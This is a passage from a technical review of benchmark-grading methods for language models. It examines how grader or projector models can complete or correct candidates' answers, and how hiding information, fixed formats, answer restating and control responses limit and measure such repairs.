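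Splitting the work between two calls can avoid most of this trade-off. The first call extracts an answer without access to the reference, and the second compares the extracted answer with the reference. The second call isn't given the candidate's working, so it can't finish it.

Hiding part of the candidate's reasoning may do little to stop the stronger model from repairing the answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Jev was right 64.8% of the time when given all of the unfinished reasoning and 65.0% when given only the last 1,000 tokens. Reducing repairs substantially may require sending nothing but the candidate's final response, which works only if the candidate reliably puts its answer there.

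*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, applies the same principle to images. It gives the grader the question, the reference answer, the marking criteria and the response, but not the picture or video. The grader therefore can't interpret the picture itself, but it also can't recognise a correct observation that the reference leaves out.

Hiding the candidate's identity takes almost no effort. *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing agents that operate computers, labels two runs only by their side of the screen, and its server withholds the names until the judge has voted. The judge prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) instead tells the judge not to favour certain assistants' names. Withholding the names is safer, since the judge can't favour a name it doesn't have. But the judge may still recognise a model's style, and anonymity doesn't prevent it from repairing an answer.

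### Cascaded information disclosure

Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, combined several of these measures. For multiple-choice questions, their method has two stages:

1. The candidate sees the question without its options and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The prompt explains that another AI, which can see the options, will rely on this analysis. It forbids the candidate to refuse because the options are missing, and to quote, paraphrase or repeat the question.
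2. A model called the projector receives the candidate's response and the options, but not the question. It picks the option that best matches the response.

The projector is prompted not to solve the original question, and to judge the options only by how well they fit the response. If the answers are numbers, it must convert them to the same units and choose the closest. Otherwise it compares the main ideas or equations. Ties are broken alphabetically. The projector must always pick an option, even if the match is poor, so a response that contains no answer still receives a letter. A version of the method for mathematics problems hides the numbers in the question instead.

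Yan and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the standard test, each model saw the question with its options and chose a letter. In the two-stage test, the projector was either GPT-4o, Phi-4 (a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters) or the candidate itself. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GPQA-Diamond and ARC-Challenge. The last row gives the difference between the best and worst models.

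| Candidate | GPQA-Diamond: standard | Own projector | Phi-4 projector | GPT-4o projector | ARC-Challenge: standard | Own projector | Phi-4 projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.7 | 31.8 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 82.5 | 80.4 | 87.7 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 30.3 | 31.3 | 31.8 | 35.3 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 32.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 37.4 | 87.2 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 41.4 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 37.9 | 92.1 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
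| Phi-4 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 47.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 47.0 | 42.4 | 44.9 | 46.5 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 92.9 |
| Gap | 37.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 5.2 |

On both benchmarks the gap is much smaller in the two-stage test. Yan and colleagues conclude that standard tests understate the ability of small models and so exaggerate the differences between models. They argue that small models often lose marks because they don't follow the required answer format, and that they reason better when they can work on the problem first and the format later.

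One of their examples concerns a quantum channel, a mathematical description of how noise changes a quantum state. When Qwen 2.5-7B could see the options, it began correctly but then changed its result to match one of them. Without the options, its derivation stayed consistent.

### Why the gap between models narrows

Two other explanations also fit the published figures. The forced choice may give weak models credit for guesses, and a strong projector may give them outside help. The calculations below are not from Yan and colleagues, but they use the scores and failure rates in their paper.

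**Forced choice.** In the standard test on GPQA-Diamond, 29.3% of Llama 3.1-8B's responses had no readable answer, and each of these counted as wrong. In the two-stage test, every response received a letter. If Llama had guessed at random among four options on the unreadable responses alone, it would have gained 7.3 points:

20.7 + (0.25 × 29.3) = 28.0

Its score with its own projector was 31.8%, which leaves 3.8 points, or seven to eight questions out of 198. A score of about 30% on that many questions has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the remaining 3.8 points could easily be due to chance.

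The standard score of 20.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so Yan and colleagues are right that formatting lowered it. But Llama was right on only 29.3% of the responses that had a readable answer. The two-stage score is close to that figure and is only modest evidence that Llama can solve these problems.

The results for the other two small models are even weaker evidence that hiding the options improves their reasoning. Gemma 2-9B gained one point with its own projector, less than the 1.4 points that guessing on the 5.6% of its responses that were unreadable would have added. Qwen 2.5-7B lost two points.

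A change of prompt had a much larger effect on Gemma. In a widely used evaluation program, it scored 14.7% on GPQA-Diamond, and 45% of its responses had no readable answer. With the researchers' own prompt and extraction rule, it scored 30.3% with the options still shown. A standard test with a better prompt and extraction rule can therefore measure much of the ability that a standard test otherwise misses.

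When each model was its own projector, the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed by 16.2 points, from 37.4 to 21.2. The lowest score rose by 9.6 points, and random guessing could account for 7.3 of those. The highest score fell by 6.6 points because Phi-4 scored lower without the options.

Some of that drop may reflect questions that are hard to answer without options, such as the ARC-Challenge question "Which of these is not part of an atom?" To test this, Yan and colleagues rewrote the GPQA-Diamond questions by hand so each one made sense alone. The six scores moved by up to 5.6 points, some up and some down, and the average hardly changed. This suggests missing context is not a major problem on that benchmark. The finding is compatible with the stricter count by Chandak and colleagues, because a projector can use the options to settle an ambiguity that a grader with only a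 reference answer could not.

A candidate model that acts as its own projector adds no other model's knowledge. If the projector only matches answers, switching to a stronger one while keeping the same responses should change the score little. On ARC-Challenge, switching to Phi-4 added 7.3 points for Llama, 5.5 for Gemma and 6.2 for Qwen 2.5-7B, but only about two points for each of the two larger Qwen models. We would expect this pattern if Phi-4 were correcting wrong answers, since the small models give more of them.

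The same pattern would appear if small models were bad at matching responses to options and so lost some of their own right answers. When Yan and colleagues gave the three small models correct expert explanations to match, the models missed the right option in 1.5% to 7.1% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Llama had the highest of these rates, and losses on that scale could account for most of its gain. Qwen 2.5-7B missed at most 2.2%, which would explain about two points of its 6.2-point gain. The other four may come from outside help, but Qwen's true losses may be larger, because candidates' own responses are probably harder to match than expert explanations.

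The results with GPT-4o are harder to interpret. On GPQA-Diamond, it raised the scores of all three small models compared with their own projectors, but lowered those of Qwen 2.5-14B and Phi-4. A projector that relies partly on its own answers would have this effect, because it would correct some of the weak models' wrong answers and replace some of the strong models' right ones. But with 198 questions, chance could also produce differences of this size. Yan and colleagues note that the gap shrinks as the projector gets stronger, but this doesn't hold on GPQA-Main, the 448-question set from which GPQA-Diamond is drawn, where the gap was 16.9 points with the models' own projectors, 15.2 with Phi-4 and 17.9 with GPT-4o.

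A narrow gap is also weak evidence of accurate measurement. The researchers tried a projector that uses no language model and picks the option that shares the most wording with the response. This projector can't solve anything, yet it gave a gap of 14.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, narrower than the 19.7 points with Phi-4 as the projector. The gap was narrower mainly because the word-matching projector missed the strong models' right answers. Phi-4's score fell to 34.3%, from 51.5% with a language model as the projector.

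The gap did not narrow among stronger candidates either. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores of GPT-4.1 and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 spanned 8.6 points in the standard test and 9.6 points when each model was its own projector. GPT-4.1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek model lost 6.6 and 5.1 points, while the reasoning version gained 7.6. Unreadable answers can't explain that gain, since only 3.5% of the reasoning version's standard responses were unreadable.

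For multiple-choice questions, better reasoning by small models probably accounts for little of the narrowing. Forced choice explains much of the rise at the bottom of the GPQA-Diamond table, and the loss of the options explains the fall at the top. Outside help plausibly caused part of the further narrowing on ARC-Challenge. The two-stage test is still useful because it measures whether a model can produce an answer without seeing the options, which is a harder and often more realistic task. However, its scores still depend on the projector.

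### What the options reveal

The projector never receives the question, but it receives the options, and language models can often choose the right one from these alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open-weight models only the answer options from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of commonsense reasoning). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. Larger models tended to do better.

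Newer models can also guess answers without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), all 12 models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC-Challenge. Longer reasoning helped only slightly, so limiting the length of a model's output may not prevent this kind of guessing.

Some of the clues are superficial. The right option may be the only one of its kind, or people may have written it while a model wrote the wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. Without that training it scored 23%. On the original MMLU, which has four options per question, the trained model scored 39%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and this may have made the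 right ones easier to detect.

Models can also infer the question from the options. The 2024 study asked LLaMA-2 70B to write a question that would fit a set of options from ARC-Challenge and then answer it. The study examined 43 of the model's questions that were answerable and led to the right option, and 42% of them had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions that led to a wrong option matched the original.

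The 2025 study looked at cases where newer models had guessed the question in their reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, the guess matched the original in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. Balepur and colleagues point out that guessing the question takes real skill, so success without the question doesn't always mean a benchmark is flawed. For a projector, the same skill is a problem because it undoes the effect of hiding the question.

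These results suggest that a projector forced to choose an option when the response contains no answer may be right more than 25% of the time. Its repair rate on such responses could be as high as its accuracy from the options alone, which for GPT-5 on ARC-Challenge would be more than half. The rate could be higher still if the response contains useful working. Hiding the question is likely to be most effective on benchmarks whose options reveal little about the answer. A designer can check how much they reveal by running the projector on the options with no response, which takes little compute.

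### What the response reveals

Responses tend to repeat the question even when the prompt forbids it. Phi-4's response to the ARC-Challenge question about atoms began, "To determine which component is not part of an atom", which revealed the question to the projector, also Phi-4. Longer responses will usually reveal more, since it is hard to explain a calculation without mentioning its quantities.

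An evaluation could remove such sentences before the projector receives them, but a rule or a model would have to decide what to remove, and either could delete part of the answer. It is simpler to send only the candidate's final answer. Yan and colleagues already prompt candidates to put this in a separate field, so it could be sent without the reasoning. This would disadvantage candidates that complete the answer in their reasoning but then put an incomplete version in that field.

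### Whether an instruction not to solve is enough

In the example about atoms, the projector followed its instructions. The candidate had concluded that "a molecule, ion, nucleus, quark, or photon" is not part of an atom. The right option was "isotope". The projector chose "nucleus" because the response had named it, although its own output stated that isotopes are not a fundamental part of an atom's structure. A projector that relied on its own knowledge first could have corrected the answer.

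The quantum channel example is less clear. Qwen 2.5-7B gave a general formula and listed the terms to insert into it. Phi-4, as the projector, inserted them and compared the expanded formula with the options. This counts as comparison if the general formula was a finished answer, but as repair if the question required the expansion. None of the options matched the result exactly, so Phi-4 chose the one it considered closest.

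Two examples can't show how often projectors follow the instruction. Yan and colleagues did not compare projectors with and without it, so its effect is unknown. The closest evidence is the swapped-reference tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, where telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference helped but left most of the problem unsolved.

An instruction is more reliable when the evaluation can check whether the model followed it. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model judges programs and must assess each one "exactly as given, never a fixed or rewritten version of it". If it decides that a program gives wrong answers, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and the evaluation runs the program on that input. This makes an unfair rejection easy to detect. The judge doesn't have to supply evidence when it accepts a program, so the check offers less protection when the judge mentally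 corrects a bug and overlooks it.

The instruction not to solve the question also conflicts with the requirement that the projector choose an option. When a response gives no answer, the projector has nothing to match, so it has to guess or use its own knowledge. Allowing it to report that no option matches would remove this conflict. Some right answers would then get no credit, because a cautious projector might reject a response that differs from the right option only in rounding or wording. Llama 3.1-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond would probably also fall, since some of its credit there seems to come from guesses.

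## Rewording the question or the output so that a repair is harder

Hiding the question from an evaluator model helps little if the candidate's response reveals it. Designers can also require the candidate to answer with a formula without numbers, or with a final line that a program can read, so that the evaluator has less to do and fewer chances to correct anything.

### Replacing the numbers with variables

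In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, then used the templates to generate many versions of each question. Yan and colleagues instead gave candidates the templates themselves, as their version of cascaded information disclosure for maths problems.

In one of the original questions, Brett is 14. Four years from now, the age of his sister Angela will be three times Brett's present age. The question asks how old Angela is today. The template calls Brett's age "age1", the number of years "years" and the multiple "mult". The test then has three steps:

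1. The candidate reads the template and gives a formula. Gemma 2-9B correctly answered mult × age1 − years.
2. The projector, here acting as a converter, turns the formula in the response into Python code.
3. A program runs the code with the values 14, 3 and 4, which gives 3 × 14 − 4 = 38.

The converter doesn't have the numbers, so it can't compute the answer, 38, from the variables, even if it could solve the original problem. This protection depends on keeping the values out of the converter's prompt. The July 2025 version of the paper specifies that the converter receives only the candidate's response. The published version is less clear, because it lists both the response and the values as inputs to the final stage.

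The converter can still correct a wrong formula. Suppose Gemma had set up the right equation, age2 + years = mult × age1, but solved it as age2 = mult × age1 + years. A faithful conversion would give 46. A converter that solved the equation again would change the plus sign to a minus, and the program would return the correct answer, 38.

A mistake in the equation itself is harder to repair, but a capable converter could still do it. Gemma's response repeated the problem's key condition almost word for word, although the prompt prohibited this, so the converter could have derived the formula from scratch. Descriptive variable names also help the converter. Names such as x and y would reveal less, though they might make the problem harder for the candidate.

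The published example has another weakness, which Yan and colleagues don't discuss. After the question, the template lists the permitted range of each variable and the condition age1 × mult − years > 0, which keeps the answer positive. The left side of that condition is the formula for the answer, so a candidate that received the whole template could have copied it without solving anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote such conditions so that the generated problems would have sensible answers, and other templates may leak the answer in the same way. Anyone who reuses the templates for this purpose should remove the conditions from the candidate's prompt.

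A wrong formula can also produce the right number by coincidence. If a candidate confuses "years" with "mult", its formula still gives the right number whenever the two values are equal. Running each formula with several sets of values would expose most such errors with almost no extra compute.

### What each step adds to the score

The table gives the percentage of the 100 questions answered correctly. In the standard test, candidates answered the original questions with numbers. In the other three columns, they answered the templates, and a text-matching rule, the candidate itself or Phi-4 converted the formula into code.

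| Candidate | Standard | Rule | Candidate converts | Phi-4 converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 21 | 59 | 70 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 76 | 48 | 75 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 80 | 75 | 85 | 84 |
| Phi-4 | 52 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 87 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Yan and colleagues present Gemma's rise from 21% to 74% as evidence that the standard test hid its ability. The test did hide it, but the variables may have had nothing to do with the rise. Most of the rise, from 21% to 59%, involved no second model and probably reflects a faulty baseline.

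For these questions, Yan and colleagues used a popular evaluation program that doesn't apply a model's chat template. Gemma's standard response to the question about Brett repeated parts of the question in garbled form, gave no answer and offered to help with anything else. On GPQA-Diamond, the missing chat template made about 90% of Phi-4's responses unreadable. The researchers wrote a better standard prompt for the multiple-choice tests, but not for GSM8K.

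Mirzadeh and colleagues tested Gemma 2-9B on the same 100 original questions, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 87%. Its score on the symbolic test is 13 points lower. The comparison isn't exact, because the two prompts differ in more than the chat template, but it gives little reason to think that using variables led Gemma to reason better.

The symbolic test also removes the arithmetic, which could make it easier. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested formulation and calculation separately, and found that models that didn't write out their working were better at formulating a problem than at calculating the result. Writing out the working raised four models' accuracy by an average of 58.7 points at calculation, but only 6.7 at writing formulas with variables. Since Yan and colleagues let candidates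 write out their working in both tests, arithmetic was probably a minor obstacle.

Gemma's score next rose from 59% to 70%, a net gain of 11 questions, when Gemma converted the formulas in its own responses that the rule couldn't run. The rule had failed on 33 of Gemma's 100 responses, and 59 of the other 67 were right. Some of the gain may come from corrections Gemma made on a second look, but no other model contributed.

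Only the last step, from 70% to 74%, could include corrections by Phi-4. It may have fixed a few wrong formulas, or it may just have written cleaner code, and four questions are too few to tell which.

The results for the other candidates are better evidence. Using Phi-4 as the converter instead of the candidate itself raised Llama's score by two points and Gemma's by four, but lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's by five and Qwen 2.5-14B's by one, for an average change of zero. On ARC-Challenge, the same switch had added between 5.5 and 7.3 points for each of the three small models. Phi-4 also scored 91% on the symbolic questions itself, so if it had solved them while converting Llama's responses, Llama should have scored far more than 42%. The test used only one converter and 100 questions, but it suggests that withholding the numbers prevents most repairs.

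Some candidates don't need a language model as the converter. For Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5-32B, the rule could run every formula and gave the same score as the other methods. It worked much less well for the smaller models, with failure rates of 40% for Qwen 2.5-7B and 47% for Llama.

The candidate can also write the whole program. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, asked models for a Python function that contains the question's numbers and returns the answer. A Python interpreter ran the function, so no second language model handled the response. This works with ordinary questions, whereas templates take considerable manual work. However, a model that reasons well but programs badly will lose marks.

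### When "none of the others" is the right option

Yan and colleagues also reworded the options in each GPQA-Diamond question, replacing the correct one with "None of the other choices", which then became the correct answer. The table gives the two-stage scores with Phi-4 as the projector.

| Candidate | Original options | After the swap | Change in questions (of 198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.8% | 37.4% | +9 |
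| Gemma 2-9B | 31.8% | 37.4% | +11 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 34.8% | 41.4% | +13 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 41.9% | 41.9% | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 51.5% | 46.0% | −11 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 44.9% | 43.4% | −3 |

The gap between the best and worst candidates fell from 19.7 points to 8.6. Yan and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, but harder questions can't explain why the three weakest candidates improved. Candidates don't see the options in the two-stage test, and the researchers used settings that should make a model give the same response each time. The swap therefore changed only the projector's task.

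A different explanation, which Yan and colleagues don't propose, is that wrong answers began to earn credit. After the swap, "None of the other choices" is right for every question, so a candidate's score is the share of its responses for which Phi-4 picked that option. Phi-4 should pick it when the candidate gave the right answer, because the other three options don't match. They also don't match a wrong answer that isn't among them, so Phi-4 may pick it then too. Before the swap, Phi-4 would have had to assign such an answer to the nearest option, which was often wrong. Weak candidates give more wrong answers, so they gain the most.

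The bias formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the original scores are the true ones and Phi-4 makes errors at the same rates for every candidate, the best-fit straight line through the six pairs of scores implies a repair rate of about 25% and a loss rate of about 34%. With those rates, scores below about 42% rise and scores above it fall, as they do in the table. These rates are only illustrative, because the original scores include some lucky guesses and chance could account for part of each change.

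Phi-4 could also have worked out the right answer itself and seen that none of the three remaining options matched it. The scores don't show whether it did this or found that the candidate's wrong answer matched none of the options. In both cases, a response without the right answer gets credit.

How readily the projector rejects the listed options seems to matter. When Llama and Gemma acted as their own projectors, the swap lowered each model's score by about 3.5 points. The projector's prompt also conflicts with the new option, because it forbids claiming that no option matches. A projector that followed this instruction literally would avoid "None of the other choices" even when the candidate was right, which may be why Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5-32B lost marks.

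If a designer lets the projector report that no option matches, that report should therefore never earn credit.

### Questions that make sense without their options

If a question works without its options, the evaluation can drop them and compare the candidate's short answer with the reference answer. The evaluator model then has no options to guess from. The question about the runner needs no change because it asks for a speed. The question about atoms has many right answers without the options, and rewording it to point to "isotope" would change what it tests.

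Yan and colleagues tested rewritten GPQA-Diamond questions, found small changes in scores, and concluded that manual rewriting is unnecessary. That is reasonable for the average score, but Qwen 2.5-14B lost 5.6 points, or 11 questions. Rewording that should have made the questions clearer can therefore change one model's score by as much as the gap between some models.

A language model could reword the questions to save work, but it might change their answers, as GPT-4 sometimes did in *MathCAMPS*. Someone should check that each reworded question still has the same answer and doesn't reveal it.

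### Fixed output formats

A text-matching rule can credit a wrong response only by accident, so getting responses in a format the rule can read removes most of the need for an evaluator model. Asking for a format helps some candidates. When Yan and colleagues added format instructions to the evaluation program's GPQA-Diamond prompt, unreadable responses fell from 34.3% to 16.2% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 45.0% to 19.2% for Gemma 2-9B. For Phi-4 they rose from 89.4% to 100%, because the chat template was still missing. With the template in place and a new prompt, only 0.5% of Phi-4's responses were unreadable. Faults like this are worth checking for before adding a stronger extractor.

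Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* how much the benefit varies. They asked five reasoning models for a final answer in a fixed format and compared the results with those of a more lenient method, described below. On GSM8K, three Qwen3 models scored 1.5 to 2.5 points lower with the fixed format, while R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason, scored 21.2 points lower. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 52.6% with the fixed format and 77.0% with the other method. A benchmark that accepted only the fixed format would rank these models partly by how well they follow formatting instructions.

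Lyu found that asking for a specific format doesn't make the comparison between models fair either. When the prompt asked for the answer in a LaTeX box, format still accounted for 79% of the apparent gain from extra training, compared with 86% without that request. Models with the extra training still used the box more often than those without it.

Strict formats can also interfere with reasoning, and the most damaging ones leave no room for written reasoning. In tests by Cheng, Cao and colleagues, four models' accuracy on the original word problems was 62.8 points higher on average when they could reason in writing. Formats that allow reasoning can still cause problems, as they did for the two Claude models in *Capacity, Not Format*.

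The safest arrangement is probably to prescribe a format only for the last line, which gives the answer. The weaker model can then use any notation in its reasoning, and a rule can extract the answer from that line. A response that runs out of tokens before that line still has no answer, but the evaluation can count it as unfinished instead of asking another model to complete it.

### Asking the candidate to restate its answer

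If a rule can't find the answer in a response, the evaluation can prompt the candidate model for it. In Jo and colleagues' version, called Answer Regeneration, the candidate first reasons and responds as usual. The evaluation then gives the same model the original question and its own response, followed by "Answer:", with its reasoning mode switched off. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluation compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. On other questions, the model writes a short answer that a rule can read.

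The researchers also let other models write the final answer from the candidate's response. The table gives some of their MMLU results as percentages of correct answers. The second column uses whichever of their text-matching rules worked best for each candidate.

| Candidate | Best rule | Candidate restates | Qwen3-0.6B restates | Qwen3-8B restates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
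| Qwen3-14B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 82.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 72.5 |

Qwen3-0.6B has only 600 million parameters, yet when it restates the candidates' answers, the scores are within a point of those from the candidates' own restatements. Reading an answer that is already there apparently takes very little ability. Using Qwen3-8B makes almost no difference to the larger Qwen3 models' scores but adds 3.7 points for R1-Llama-8B, the weakest candidate, as it would if Qwen3-8B were adding its own knowledge. Jo and colleagues take the results with small models as evidence that the scores are to a degree independent of the choice of model, but they still recommend that each candidate restate its own answers.

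Having the candidate restate its own answer keeps other models' knowledge out of the score. But Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the restated answer may differ from the one in the response. The candidate sees the question again and can answer it differently, so the score may not reflect the answer it first gave. For example, the model that wrote "Answer: B. Africa" about the Venus figurines might choose Europe after reading its own reasoning.

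The second attempt matters most for unfinished responses. Jo and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of them ended before the reasoning was complete. Restating produces an answer even when the unfinished response contains none, which Jo and colleagues count as an advantage. If repairs are defined by the answer stated in the original response, a correct answer produced this way is a repair, even though the candidate produced it itself.

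Completing unfinished responses can explain only part of Qwen3-32B's gain. These responses made up 2.8% of the total, and the best rule already scored 37.1% of them as right. Completing the rest correctly would therefore add less than 1.8 points, while the actual gain was 5.0. For R1-Llama-8B, the same calculation gives up to 4.9 points, so completion could account for all of its 4.0-point gain.

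Human readers checked 300 MMLU responses for which the rule and the restated answer disagreed, and the restated answer matched their reading far more often. This is stronger evidence for the method than its higher scores or its ranking of larger Qwen3 models above smaller ones. The GSM8K check was less encouraging. When the two disagreed, the restated answer was correct in 16.3% of cases and the rule's answer in 6.1%, so usually neither was correct.

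A second attempt doesn't always raise a score. Yan and colleagues gave six candidate models their first responses to the GPQA-Diamond questions and told them to redo the analysis and answer again. Five lost between 1.0 and 2.5 points, and Phi-4 gained 1.0. A second attempt probably helps more when the first one was cut off.

Short restated answers can also make a grader unnecessary. Jo and colleagues used simple text matching to compare Qwen3-32B's restated answers with the accepted answers in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that lists many accepted forms of each answer. In a sample of 100, the matching accepted none of the 25 wrong answers and rejected 10 of the 75 right ones. When R1-Llama-8B graded a sample of its own responses, it accepted 64 of 70 wrong answers.

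To limit the effect of the second attempt, evaluators can keep the first answer whenever a rule finds one in the required place, and ask the candidate again only when the rule finds none. The decision to ask again then doesn't depend on whether the first answer was right, as it would if only wrong answers were regraded. Publishing the score with and without the restated answers shows how many marks came from the second attempt.

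## Testing the grading step with answers whose marks are known

Hiding information and fixing the output format make repairs harder. To measure how many still happen, a designer can give the grading step responses whose correct marks are already known and count its mistakes. A positive control is a response that deserves credit, so rejecting it is a loss. A negative control deserves no credit, so accepting it is a repair. A test needs both, because a grader could pass every positive control by accepting everything, or every negative control by rejecting everything.

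### Positive controls and GPQA's expert explanations

The experts who wrote GPQA's questions also wrote an explanation of each answer. Yan and colleagues tested six open-weight models as projectors and as judges by giving them these explanations in place of a candidate's responses. The judges marked each explanation correct or incorrect, with or without the reference answer. Every explanation supports the right answer, so a perfect evaluator would score 100% in both roles. The table gives the percentages for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond.

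| Evaluator model | Projector chose the right option | Judge with the answer accepted | Judge without the answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 92.9 | 64.1 | 18.7 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 97.5 | 96.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 98.5 | 68.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 99.0 | 91.9 | 38.9 |
| Phi-4 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 99.5 | 93.9 | 62.1 |

The projectors' loss rates were therefore between 0.5% and 7.1%, compared with 4.0% to 35.9% for judges given the answer. Yan and colleagues conclude that projectors are far more reliable than judges, but the judges had a harder task. A projector only has to find the closest of four options, and would be right a quarter of the time by guessing. The judge's prompt also asks whether each step is justified and whether the reasoning covers every aspect of the question, so a judge could fail a short explanation with the right answer. Llama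 may also have lost marks for unreadable verdicts, which made up 11.6% of its verdicts when it judged its own responses to these questions.

Since candidates' own responses are probably harder to interpret than expert explanations, these figures are best read as a minimum.

Explanations that argue for the right option give no information about the repair rate. A projector that ignored them and solved every question correctly itself would score 100% on this test, but it would also give every candidate 100%, whatever the candidate had written. Even a projector that reads the explanations can misread one and still choose the right option because it knows the answer. To detect this, a designer could rewrite each explanation so that it argues for a wrong option. A faithful projector would then choose that option, so a right choice would suggest that the projector had relied on its own knowledge.

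Positive controls should also include correct answers written in different forms. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms.

The position of the answer within a response matters too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first used a scorer that took the last option mentioned in a response. Some models stated their answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, so the scorer recorded a rejected option. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points over its wordier base model. Testing the scorer on a few right answers followed by a discussion of the alternatives would have exposed the fault.

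Controls need to go through the whole pipeline, including the code that prepares responses for the grader. In another of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's tests, that code left a stray marker in front of otherwise correct answers, so the judge failed them. After the researchers fixed the code, the measured effect of fine-tuning changed from a loss of ability to a gain.

### Five kinds of negative control

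Negative controls differ in how much they help an evaluator model that tends to supply the answer. The table gives a possible example of each for the question about the runner who covers 100 metres in 20 seconds.

| Negative control | Example | Fault that an acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | a blank space | giving credit when there is nothing to read |
| Response to another question | "Protons and neutrons make up the nucleus." | not checking the response against the question |
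| Fluent wrong solution | a page of working that multiplies the two numbers and ends with 2,000 m/s | rewarding plausible writing |
| Right solution with one planted error | "100 / 20 = 4, so the speed is 4 m/s." | correcting the candidate's mistake |
| Response cut before its conclusion | "The runner covers 100 metres in 20 seconds, so" | finishing the candidate's work |

**Empty responses** are worth testing because some judges mark them correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, its reference answer and a single blank space as the response. On a mixed set of factual and commonsense questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the blank 76.8% of the time, Qwen 2.5 72B 49.7% and GPT-4o 9.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 accepted 0.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 none. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended reasoning questions, GPT-4o's rate rose to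 25.5% and Claude's to 3.9%, so a judge that rejects blanks on one benchmark still needs testing on the next. Judges often accepted stock phrases that open a solution without solving anything at even higher rates than the blank.

A larger judge was not always safer. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted the blank answer on the mixed set 9.8% of the time, about a fifth as often as the 72B model. The larger model may have worked out the answer from the question, seen that its own answer agreed with the reference, and given the candidate credit for it. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the question from the judge's prompt made these errors much less common, which would fit this explanation.

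An extractor or projector that chooses among options should return "no answer" when given an empty response, a test that xFinder failed.

**A response to another question** requires no new writing, since the designer can shuffle responses the candidates have already written. The expected score can be above zero. If each response names only one of four letters, about a quarter of the shuffled ones will name the right letter by coincidence, and a faithful extractor will record it. The designer can count these coincidences in advance and treat only additional acceptances as errors. The swapped-reference tests created a similar mismatch by changing the reference and keeping the question.

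The candidates' own failures are the best source of fluent wrong solutions, once a person has confirmed that they are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A text rule accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

The failures in the control set should come from models as strong as those the benchmark will measure. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% when a stronger model had written them, so its repair rate rose from 32% to 83%. A control set made from last year's models could badly understate the repair rate for this year's.

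A planted error has to change the final answer, because a response that still states the right one deserves credit. Changing only the last line tests whether the evaluator marks the sound working instead of the stated answer. Changing an earlier step and carrying the mistake through tests whether the evaluator redoes the calculation. Ospanov and colleagues used flawed Olympiad proofs as controls of this kind for partial marks.

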